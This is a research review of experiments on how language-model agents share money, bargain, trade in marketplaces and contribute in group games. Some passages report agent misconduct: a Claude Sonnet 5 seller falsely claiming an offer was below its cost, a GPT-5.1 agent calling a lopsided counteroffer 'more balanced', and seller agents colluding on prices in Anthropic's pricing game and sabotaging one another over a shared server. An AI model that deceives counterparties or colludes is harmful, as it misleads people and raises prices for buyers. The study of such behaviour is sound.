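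Estimates of how much money the proposers lost are based on the assumptions that people accept any offer of at least 25% and that an AI responder accepts whatever the same model had said it would accept. Llama 3.3 70B, playing for itself against another AI, lost 96% of what it could have earned because it gave nearly everything away. The distilled DeepSeek model lost 100% when it advised a person against an AI, because it offered too little. Its offers of about 10% were lower than it would have accepted itself, so the calculation counts them all as refused. The losses are therefore a poor measure of generosity, although a person the model was acting for would be unhappy with either result.

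### Swapping goods

A diamond, a radio and a barrel of rum are much harder to split evenly than $10. Han and colleagues used such goods in their September 2026 audit, in which four pirates share ten items. They compared the answers of 150 people with those of Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, a distilled 70B version of it, and GPT-5.6-Terra.

In the condition most relevant to self-restraint, the model is told how much it values each pirate's bundle and how much each of the others values their own bundle and the model's. It can then keep its bundle or swap with one of them. Nothing in the question indicates that the other pirate could object, so a swap can be a way of taking something from them.

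Suppose the model values its own bundle at $55 and has the following options.

| Swap with | Gain or loss for the model | Gain or loss for the other pirate | Kind of swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 | +$15 | −$20 | Selfish |
| Pirate 2 | +$10 | +$30 | Mutually beneficial |
| Pirate 3 | −$10 | +$45 | Selfless |

A purely selfish agent would swap with Pirate 1. An agent that wants the largest total would swap with Pirate 2, or with Pirate 3 if Pirate 2 weren't there.

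When a mutually beneficial swap was available, every model made such a swap over 80% of the time, while people did less than half the time. A substantial fraction of people made selfless swaps, but most models never did. Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made selfish swaps significantly more often than people did. Han and colleagues see this as a sign that models act more like the self-interested agents of economic theory.

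Some of the difference between people and the models may come from people making mistakes with the numbers. Each question contains ten dollar values, and a person who misreads one can easily miss a good swap or make a bad one that looks like a sacrifice. Such mistakes would explain why people appear both less efficient and kinder than the models, but not why three of the models were more willing than people to take a better bundle at somebody else's expense.

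The models were also harder to satisfy than people. Han and colleagues asked both whether they found shares acceptable that met the proportional standard or one of two looser versions of it. People accepted 80% of these shares when they saw only their own bundle and 86% when they saw everyone's. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% and 19% in the same two conditions. Rejecting a share in this test costs no money, unlike refusing an offer in the ultimatum game. The models that Araujo and Uhlig tested as responders in that game mostly asked for little. An agent that applied such a strict standard in a real negotiation would turn down deals that the person it represents would gladly accept.

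### Rival explanations of the generous splits

Caution about refusal accounts for part of the generosity in some models. Five models in Polachek and colleagues' study offered more when the recipient could refuse, with increases ranging from about 4 points for DeepSeek-R1 to about 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1. DeepSeek-R1's increase made up nearly its entire offer. But caution doesn't explain why GPT-4o gave away 46% as a dictator, when the recipient could not refuse. It is also a poor explanation for offers far above half, given the arithmetic above.

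A model could also be repeating what it has read about these experiments. Polachek and colleagues print two examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in the ultimatum game. Both mention that proposers usually offer about 30 or 40% and that people often refuse offers below 20%, and both end with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20, or 25%. The model uses the published results to predict the responder's reaction but offers less than the usual amount, so its choice reflects caution as much as imitation.

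If models reproduced the published averages for human players, they would give about 28% as dictators and offer about 40% as proposers in the ultimatum game. Many give half as dictators, and several offer less in the ultimatum game than they give as dictators, the reverse of the human pattern. Offers of 68% or 92% are far from both averages. Araujo and Uhlig judged from the models' written reasons that simple copying played little or no role. Those reasons are weaker evidence than the amounts, since a model can repeat a result without citing it. Models may still imitate human writing in a broader sense, because a great deal of text outside economics treats half as the fair share.

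A default to equal division fits the dictator results best. Einwiller and colleagues found even splits of dollars, water and rice, and Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half every time at three of five stakes. The default also helps explain why models that share money don't make sacrifices when they swap goods. The swap question has no obvious equal split, so a model has to look at the payoffs, and most of the models then choose what benefits them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two kinds of task mostly involved different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in both, but it gave away 22% as a dictator, so it had no strong tendency to split evenly.

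The default is evidently easy to override. GPT-4's offer dropped from 49% to 22% when the instructions argued for a low offer, and Sonnet 4.5 stopped splitting evenly at 2,000 rupees. An even split may not always be a reflex, however. In Einwiller and colleagues' study, DeepSeek used more words such as "because" and "therefore" when it split evenly than when it favoured one side. That may reflect deliberation, or only a style of writing.

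The remaining explanation is that training has given models a real preference for sharing that applies in many situations. The best evidence comes from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, which ran the dictator game with two prompts that differed in one word, describing the decision-maker as either generous or selfish. Llama 3.1 8B gave 49.1% under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into simpler features, to find the features that differed most between the two conditions. From these it calculated a direction in the model's internal activity that leads from selfish to generous choices.

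They then removed the description and pushed the model's activity along this direction while it answered. Pushing towards generosity brought its dictator gifts closer to half, and pushing the other way brought them closer to zero. The same direction also worked, without adjustment, in games the researchers had not used to find it. It raised or lowered ultimatum offers, the lowest offers the model would accept, and contributions to a common pot. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Llama normally invested 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when the researchers pushed it towards generosity and 2.8% when they pushed it towards selfishness.

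At least one small model has an internal direction that affects sharing in general, which recall of one famous game would not produce. It is less clear whether this direction is a preference. The researchers derived it from prompts that describe a character, so it may represent how generous people behave, which a model can encode without tending to behave that way. The amount the model gives is also inconsistent across games. Without steering along this direction, it gave away 46.4% in the dictator game but invested only 16.4% in the trust game, where the other player gains more from each unit sent and may send some back.

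*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* reports evidence against a stable preference. For each game, the researchers wrote 40 descriptions with identical payoffs. For a given description, they compared predictions based on a model's choices under other descriptions with predictions based on that description itself, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The average for four models was 0.05 in a choice between lotteries, 0.48 in the ultimatum game and 0.53 in the dictator game. A high value means that a model's gifts under one description are a poor guide to its gifts under another. The scale measures how often the results differ, not by how many dollars, so a high value doesn't show that generous models turned selfish.

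Asking the models to reason step by step improved results in most of the games but made them about 21% worse in the ultimatum game, apparently because the particular story introduced ideas about fairness into the reasoning. The four models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Llama 3.1) are small or old. DeepSeek-R1 was much more consistent, but the researchers tested it only in games that don't involve sharing.

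These two findings are compatible, because a model may have a general tendency whose strength depends on how each situation is worded. People are sensitive to wording too, but a developer can't learn much about how an agent will treat a customer from a preference that changes with the description. Testing a wider range of situations would help. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that a handful of similar games is not enough to distinguish a quirk of one setting from a general disposition.

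It is also unclear at which stage of training the tendency appears. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training in which models learn from people's ratings of their answers, makes models too accommodating. This is plausible, since raters tend to like polite and helpful answers. But to test the idea, the researchers would have needed to compare a model with its version from before post-training, which they did not do.

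OpenAI's models show that one can infer little about a new model from its relatives. GPT-5 mini offered 8% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's neutral version of the ultimatum game. The larger model that Polachek and colleagues call GPT-5.1 offered 45%, although the instructions recommended offering the minimum. The difference could come from model size or from the request to respond as a human, and no experiment has separated the two. GPT-5.6-Terra is the newest model in these studies and the only one from 2026, but Han and colleagues asked it only about treasure, not money.

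## Stronger and better-informed agents in negotiations and markets

Both sides in a negotiation can usually make and refuse offers, so the advantage goes to the agent that bargains better or knows more, whereas the rules of a dictator or ultimatum game give one player the advantage. Anthropic's marketplace experiment, *Project Deal*, gives a direct estimate of what bargaining skill is worth, because a stronger and a weaker model sold the same belongings on behalf of the same people.

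### A stronger and a weaker model in one marketplace

Anthropic ran the marketplace for a week in December 2025 in its San Francisco office. The agents of 69 employees listed items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat platform. Four copies of the market ran side by side with the same people and instructions. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, in which people later handed over the goods their agents had sold. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after completing a survey.

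The table shows what a person gained by having Opus instead of Haiku.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

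These sums are small, but the prices were also low, with a mean of $20.05 and a median of $12. Together, the two price effects imply that an item would cost about $5 more, a quarter of the mean price, if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. The estimates cover only completed sales, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents also found better opportunities. In a narrower comparison of 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

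The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their worse deals, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. If one end of the scale meant "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", Opus's high prices as a seller and low prices as a buyer would pull the average in opposite directions, so it could stay near 4 even if people had noticed every bad deal.

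The rankings are better evidence. In the survey, participants saw their results from all four markets and ranked them from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. A split that uneven could easily occur by chance, but with so few people, the survey could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

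### Skill is not the same as a decision to use it

The Opus agents got better prices than the Haiku agents did, so they used some of their advantage, but this doesn't show how much they left unused. To measure self-restraint, researchers would need to know the most each buyer would have paid and the least each seller would have accepted, and calculate how much of the gap each agent took. The interviews before the experiment recorded some of these limits, so a new analysis could attempt this.

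Anthropic also doesn't report telling any agent which model it was dealing with. An agent that doesn't know it is the stronger one cannot decide to hold back against a weaker one. Some of the advantage may not have come at a weak negotiator's expense. In one market, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The first seller did better largely because it started higher and had competing bidders.

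Researchers could test for self-restraint directly by rerunning the mixed markets and telling half of the Opus agents that the other side has a weaker model. The informed agents would be holding back if they settled for less than the uninformed ones, and exploiting what they had learned if they got more.

The instructions people gave their agents made little difference. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which was not significant either.

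Instructions to negotiate aggressively may still have an effect. For buyers, the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% confidence interval from paying roughly $3.30 less to paying $4.50 more. That range includes a saving larger than the $2.45 a buyer gained from having Opus. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

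A friendly tone is weak evidence of how hard an agent bargains. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In an all-Opus market, this agent told the seller of the folding bike that she might be the ray of sunshine it had been searching for, and wiped away an imaginary tear. It also offered $55 when she asked for $75, and they settled on $65, $10 below her asking price.

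Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested the same idea with more control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well each agent knew its principal. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their principals, rather than because they traded badly.

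The researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. This supports the finding from the first marketplace, since the researchers chose the instructions themselves this time. But both experiments used Claude models and volunteers from one company, who had little to lose. Restraint is also harder to recognize when an agent knows little about its principal. An agent that gives up a book its principal would have loved may look generous when it has only misjudged the principal's taste.

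### Models that conceded more than people

Earlier language models made large concessions when bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of agents using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both could gain by trading it for green chips.

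The players took turns proposing a swap, which either of the other two could accept. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People mostly proposed swaps that benefited them and asked for about as many chips as they offered. But the models often proposed swaps that earned them little or even lost them money, sometimes offering five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted.

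Generosity did not make the groups of language models richer. Qian and colleagues also wrote a program that estimated the other players' values from their past decisions and always proposed the swap with the highest expected profit for itself. When copies of this program played together, they often refused each other's offers, but their groups still achieved between 74% and 80% of the possible gains. The language models often gave away chips early and then lacked the ones they needed for a better swap later.

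Some of these concessions were probably mistakes. A player told to maximize its own gain has no reason to propose a swap that loses money, unless the swap could bring it something later. Two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades, which suggests that the game's bookkeeping was hard for models of that period. Qian and colleagues suggest other causes, including training on cooperative conversations and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes, but did not test them.

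In the experiment, people played only with people and models only with copies of themselves, so it also doesn't show how such an agent would do against a person. The researchers point out that a person who noticed that an agent gave way easily might demand more.

### When agents know the other side's exact values

Information is a separate advantage from skill. A skilled negotiator who doesn't know what the other side would accept has to guess, and gives up some of the possible gain as a result. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested what changes when agents learn each other's exact values. It used ten recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Each model mostly dealt with copies of itself, so neither side had more skill. Every agent had instructions to maximize its own gain, so the results don't show how much the same models would take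 without those instructions.

**A single sale.** The simplest of the three games has one seller with a cost and one buyer with a value, both numbers between 20 and 100. In one condition, each agent knows only its own number and that some price would benefit both agents; in the other, each knows both numbers. When the game allows two messages, the first agent names a price and the second accepts or refuses it, which makes this an ultimatum game where the sum to divide is the gap between cost and value.

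Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and it knows only that the buyer's value is somewhere between 40 and 100. A higher price earns more if the buyer accepts but makes a refusal more likely, and a selfish seller does best by asking for 70. If the buyer's value is 80, the buyer keeps 10 of the 40 points they share. If the buyer's value is 65, the deal fails although both could have gained. A seller who knows that the value is 80 can ask for 79 and keep 39 of the 40 points, because a buyer who cares only about money will accept.

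GPT-5.1 behaved much like this seller. Counting only completed deals, sellers who named the price got 68.8% of the gains on average without exact information and 97.3% with it. When the buyer named the price, exact information reduced the seller's share from 27.4% to 0.4%. Most of what the agent naming the price had left to the other side was evidently due to caution, since it took nearly everything once it knew how much it could demand. The model that Polachek and colleagues call GPT-5.1 had offered 45% in their ultimatum game, where the instructions asked it to respond as a human. The share a model offers in one game is therefore a poor guide to what it will take when instructed to maximize its gain.

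Exact information can lead to more deals but less balanced ones. With four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%. Erdogan and colleagues score the balance of each agreement by dividing the product of the two sides' gains by what that product would be under an even split. The average score fell from 0.84, equivalent to a 70/30 split, to 0.24, equivalent to a split of about 94/6. Grok 4.7 showed the same pattern with six messages. Every negotiation ended in a deal, but the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

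Longer conversations made the split more even for several other models. Under exact information, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six, equivalent to a move from a 94/6 split to about 64/36. Perfectly selfish players would reach the same lopsided split in both games. With six messages, the agent that speaks first also makes the last offer, since the other can only accept or refuse in the final message. The first agent could wait until then and demand almost everything, as in the two-message game, so an agent that settles for 64% takes less than it could.

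This is the closest the study comes to self-restraint by an advantaged agent, but a failure to plan ahead would produce the same behavior. Erdogan and colleagues ran the models with low reasoning effort, and an agent that doesn't think about the last message cannot exploit it. GPT-5.1 exploited it more often when it had exact information. It made an offer in the fifth of six messages in 17 of 30 negotiations, compared with 5 of 30 without exact information. In 13 of those 17, it demanded more than in its previous offer.

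**Swapping goods.** In the second game, two agents hold different amounts of two goods and can swap them. Suppose A has three apples and one pear, and B has one apple and three pears. A values an apple at 45 and a pear at 55, while B values an apple at 95 and a pear at 5. If A gives three apples for three pears, A gains 30 and B gains 270, for a total of 300. But A can offer one apple for all three pears. A then gains 120 and B gains 80, so B should still accept, although the total drops to 200.

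A can calculate how few apples B would accept if it knows the exact values, but not if it knows only that B prefers apples. Erdogan and colleagues counted the counteroffers that raised an agent's own gain while lowering the total. In markets where the second agent had more to gain from such offers, GPT-6 Sol agents made an average of 0.63 of them per negotiation when they had rankings and 1.50 when they had exact values. The second agent's share of the possible gains rose by 11.1 percentage points, about half of the 22.5 points that the first agent lost.

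The third game is an auction with three buyers and three sellers, who each submit one price without seeing the others'. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades if the buyer bids at least as much as the seller asks, at the midpoint of the two prices. Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If the buyer bids 70 and the seller asks for 50, they trade at 60. But if they know each other's limits, the seller may ask for 75 because the buyer would still gain at that price, and the buyer may bid 45 because the seller would still gain at that one. They then don't trade, and they lose the 40 points they could have shared.

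Exact information had this effect on most models. Sellers of every model asked for more above their cost, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their value. The table shows how much of the largest possible total gain the agents achieved when they knew only rankings and when they knew the exact numbers. The rankings were the other side's ordering of the goods in the swap, and the order of the traders by value and cost in the auction.

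| Game and model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swap, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swap, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Swap, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

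The models that gained from exact values in the swap had found poor swaps without them. GPT-6 Sol was already close to the maximum with rankings alone, so exact values mainly helped it demand more. With ten goods instead of two, good swaps were much harder to find, and exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models. Whether information helps depends on whether agents struggle more to find a good deal or to agree on how to divide it.

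In the auction, asking for less would have been in both sides' interest, because a buyer and seller who miss a deal worth 40 points both get nothing. A person whose agent seeks the highest possible price may end up without a sale.

**Information on one side only.** An agent has an information advantage when it knows the other side's limit but the other side doesn't know the agent's. Erdogan and colleagues also tested this in the two-message sale. When the seller named the price and was the only one who knew both limits, it gained more than when neither side had exact information, for all ten models. When the buyer named the price, this knowledge gave sellers no benefit for nine of the ten. Those sellers could only accept or refuse, and knowing the buyer's value doesn't change which offers are worth accepting for an agent that wants only money. An agent that knows more but cannot make an offer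 may still get less than an agent that knows nothing.

The better-informed side benefits more consistently in an auction, because everybody names a price. For all four models tested in auctions, the sellers' share of the gains rose when only sellers knew the exact values and fell when only buyers did. A larger share does not always mean more money, because the total gains may shrink.

The researchers also gave the exact values to a mediator, a third copy of the model told to maximize the total. The mediator proposed one swap, which each agent could accept or refuse. For the four models tested, the mediator achieved almost the largest possible total with exact values, while agents that negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values. Giving the information only to a neutral party may therefore keep its benefits and remove the negotiators' temptation to exploit it. But the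 mediator also had a different objective from the negotiators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who holds the information.

Each result comes from one run per market, and the confidence intervals do not cover how much a model's results would vary if it repeated the same negotiation. Some negotiations paired different models, but the published results average over which model had which role, so they don't show whether a stronger model takes more from a weaker one when both have full information.

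### What an agent owes the other side

Suppose an agent selling a ruby realizes that the buyer's agent is weak and could be persuaded to pay $65, although the ruby's owner would have been happy with $35. People disagree about whether the selling agent should take the extra $30.

One view is that an agent owes its principal the best lawful deal and should leave any restraint for the principal to choose. If the agent gives up $30, the principal loses $30 without having agreed to it. The agent also rarely knows which person needs the money more, because a strong agent may represent the poorer one. The buyer has an agent too and can refuse the deal. A principal who wants to be generous can ask the agent to be, as in the case of the employee who didn't want to look like a haggler.

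The opposing view is that an agent also owes the other side honesty and some restraint in exploiting its weaknesses. The defence of the loyal agent assumes both sides can look after themselves. The Anthropic employees with the weaker agent got worse prices and apparently didn't notice. People who can't tell they are losing have no reason to refuse the deal or find a better agent. If stronger agents cost more, wealthier people could gain a little on every purchase and sale. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) name greater inequality as one of the main risks of markets in which AI agents trade.

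Honesty is the easier part to settle, as long as it doesn't mean revealing everything. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. Telling the seller about the $1,000 would probably cost the buyer a lot of money. The buyer's agent can keep that figure to itself without lying, but it would be lying if it claimed that it could not pay more than $600.

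In one of the study's negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 received an offer of 25. The seller noted in its private reasoning that this would give it a profit of 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer, a GPT-5.1 agent, then reasoned that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and raised its offer to 26, close to its own limit of 26.6. The seller refused again, still claiming that the offer was below cost, and both sides got nothing. By refusing 26, the seller gave up a profit of 3.6 for its side. This is only one conversation, and the researchers do not claim that it proves an intention to deceive.

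A false description can also hide a demand for a larger share. In another conversation, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced", although the offer would have raised that agent's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even agreement. A weaker agent might have accepted the description.

It is harder to say when an agent should refuse a good deal because the other side is making a mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 agents tried 13 times to accept prices at which they would lose money. One buyer tried to accept a price of $55 for something worth $41.40 to it, even though it had written in its reasoning that it should refuse. The game's rules blocked the sale, but in a real market the buyer's principal would have lost $13.60.

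A duty of fairness would not have helped this buyer, because the seller didn't know what the item was worth to the buyer. Agents can only avoid exploiting mistakes they can recognize. A market's operator can protect people more reliably by blocking any purchase above the buyer's limit. It could also tell both sides which models represent them, or use a mediator. None of these measures requires an agent to work against its own principal.

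The remaining case is the ruby, where the agent knows it is stronger and no rule prevents the sale. The argument for taking the full $65 is good if the buyer can compare prices and walk away, but much weaker if the buyer can't practically find out that the price is high. A principal can settle the matter in advance by telling the agent how hard to bargain, provided that the agent follows such instructions. Neither of Anthropic's experiments gives much reassurance that it will.

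### Sellers that stop competing

Restraint towards a competitor can harm people who have no say in it. Anthropic tested this in 2026 with a Bertrand pricing game, in which three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. In the standard version, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others until the price is close to the wholesale price.

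Suppose four sellers pay 10 for each unit, and 100 buyers will each buy one unit for up to 20. If all four charge 16, they split the buyers evenly and each earns 25 × 6 = 150. A seller that lowers its price to 15 gets all 100 buyers and earns 500. If the others follow and the price drops to 10, the sellers earn nothing, and the buyers save 600 in total compared with a price of 16.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and suggested dividing up the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every means of direct communication, the agents used the public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

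The agreement on minimum prices is clearly collusion, but the matching prices may not be, because sellers in fierce competition also end up with identical prices, at or near the wholesale cost. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but doesn't report how far above the wholesale cost the matched prices were.

Each seller in such an agreement takes less than it could in the current round (150 instead of 500 in the example). This is probably not self-restraint by the definition used here, because a seller that undercuts the others has to expect a price war. That is the reason given in the message about burning margins. Researchers could check by telling the agents which round is the last. A seller that only fears retaliation should lower its price in that round, while one that wants to spare its competitors should keep its price the same.

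The buyers pay the same high price in either case. All four sellers earn 150, so they would get a perfect score on a fairness measure that covers only sellers. To detect the harm, researchers have to include the buyers in the measure or compare the price with the cost.

Loyalty to the principal doesn't justify the agreement either. The principal profits from it, but competition law in most countries forbids sellers from agreeing on prices. Copying a competitor's public price without any agreement is usually legal, so collusion without a private channel is harder to prevent. An instruction to maximize profit can lead to either kind of collusion, even if no principal asks for it.

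Anthropic traces the collusion partly to the similarity of the agents. Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to make the same decisions, and competition depends on at least one agent deciding differently. Similar agents do not always cooperate, however. The same report describes agents that sabotaged one another over a shared server when only one could achieve its goal, whereas sellers can all profit from a high price. Markets with agents from several developers might be more competitive, but the experiment did not test that.

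Knowing one another's exact costs may also have contributed. The agent that warned of a price war argued from the fact that everyone paid the same wholesale price of 10. Sellers might find it harder to settle on a common minimum price if they didn't know one another's costs. A market operator could test this by hiding the costs, and could separately test whether an instruction to set prices independently has any effect.

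Someone would also need the power to intervene. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. He asks whether a person harmed by the combined decisions of many agents can reach anyone with the authority to correct the harm. A buyer who pays 16 instead of 10 could complain to the seller, but the seller's agent may have only matched a public price.

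## Free-riding and contribution in groups of language models

In the pricing game, sellers that held back together harmed buyers. In a public goods game, the benefits of cooperation stay inside the group, and each agent has the advantage of sharing in whatever the others contribute.

If each player starts with 100 points in the four-player game from the first section, in which the pot doubles, all four end with 200 if everyone contributes and with 100 if nobody does. If only one player free-rides, that player ends with 250 and the three contributors end with 150 each.

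A low contribution is harder to interpret than a low dictator gift, because an agent that contributes nothing may be greedy or may just expect the others to contribute little. Even a player with enough guilt to contribute when the other three do will keep its points if it expects them all to free-ride, since contributing would leave it with 50 points and each of them with 150.

### Reasoning and giving

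Li and Shirado (2025) claim in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that step-by-step reasoning makes language models less generous. They had GPT-4o play a one-round, four-player game in which it could contribute everything or nothing to a pot that was then doubled. Over 100 trials per condition, it contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but 33% of the time when it first worked through a series of smaller questions in 15 steps. Reflection, in which the model reconsiders its first answer, lowered contributions by 57.7%.

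GPT-4o wrote the smaller questions itself, and in an example from the paper, the last of five steps was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may therefore come from the content of the steps rather than from the extra thinking.

Li and Shirado also compared reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with models that answer directly. The first figure in each pair is for the model without reasoning.

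| Models | Dictator gift | Contributed to the pot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning models gave less in every case, but Claude's contributions fell by only 6 points, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept its points even without reasoning. The two models in a pair can also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

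o1 gave away 42% in the dictator game, which complicates the view that it is a calculating egoist. A purely selfish agent would give nothing in either game. o1 may have kept its points in the contribution game because it expected the other players to keep theirs. The games also offered different choices, since a dictator could give any share while a contributor had to put in everything.

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept contributing at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740. (Contributing can at most double what a group holds in one round, so these totals presumably leave out the points players kept, or let earnings carry over.)

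In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. GPT-4o responded by contributing less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, contributions started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. Groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

### Groups that can punish

People often sustain contributions by punishing free-riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Contributions to each group's pot were multiplied by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token to give another agent one token or take three away. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and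 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Payoff per round | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
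| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

The four models without reasoning, at the top of the table, all contributed more than any reasoning model. People in the experiment that inspired the study contributed 18.3 tokens, about as much as Llama. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. This is weak evidence, since high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each played only one game, while the other models played five.

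High contributions didn't guarantee high payoffs. GPT-4o mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned less, and high-effort o3-mini earned less than it would have in a group where nobody contributed. Both punished more freely than GPT-4o, which used rewards almost exclusively. A punishment removes four tokens from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target, whereas a reward only moves a token from one agent to another.

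Sanctions also give a selfish agent a reason to contribute. In one explanation, Llama wrote that a full contribution would maximize its own payoff and might affect whom the others rewarded or punished. Llama contributed the most, but this is not clear evidence of self-restraint.

### Do newer models free-ride?

Two studies from 2026 reached different results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a small Qwen model and GPT-4o. In single-round games, the five newer models almost always defected, including the two that do not use reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games but free-rode in about 80% of its public goods games.

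That is far below the 96% contribution rate that Li and Shirado found for GPT-4o. Among other differences, Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own points and had GPT-4o reason before answering. An agent that free-rides under that instruction is doing what its principal asked.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models and finds no general decline in cooperation. In its cooperation games, most of which last ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, GPT-5.4 48.4% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3, while OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%. Differences between developers accounted for more of the variation than size, generation or reasoning ability did.

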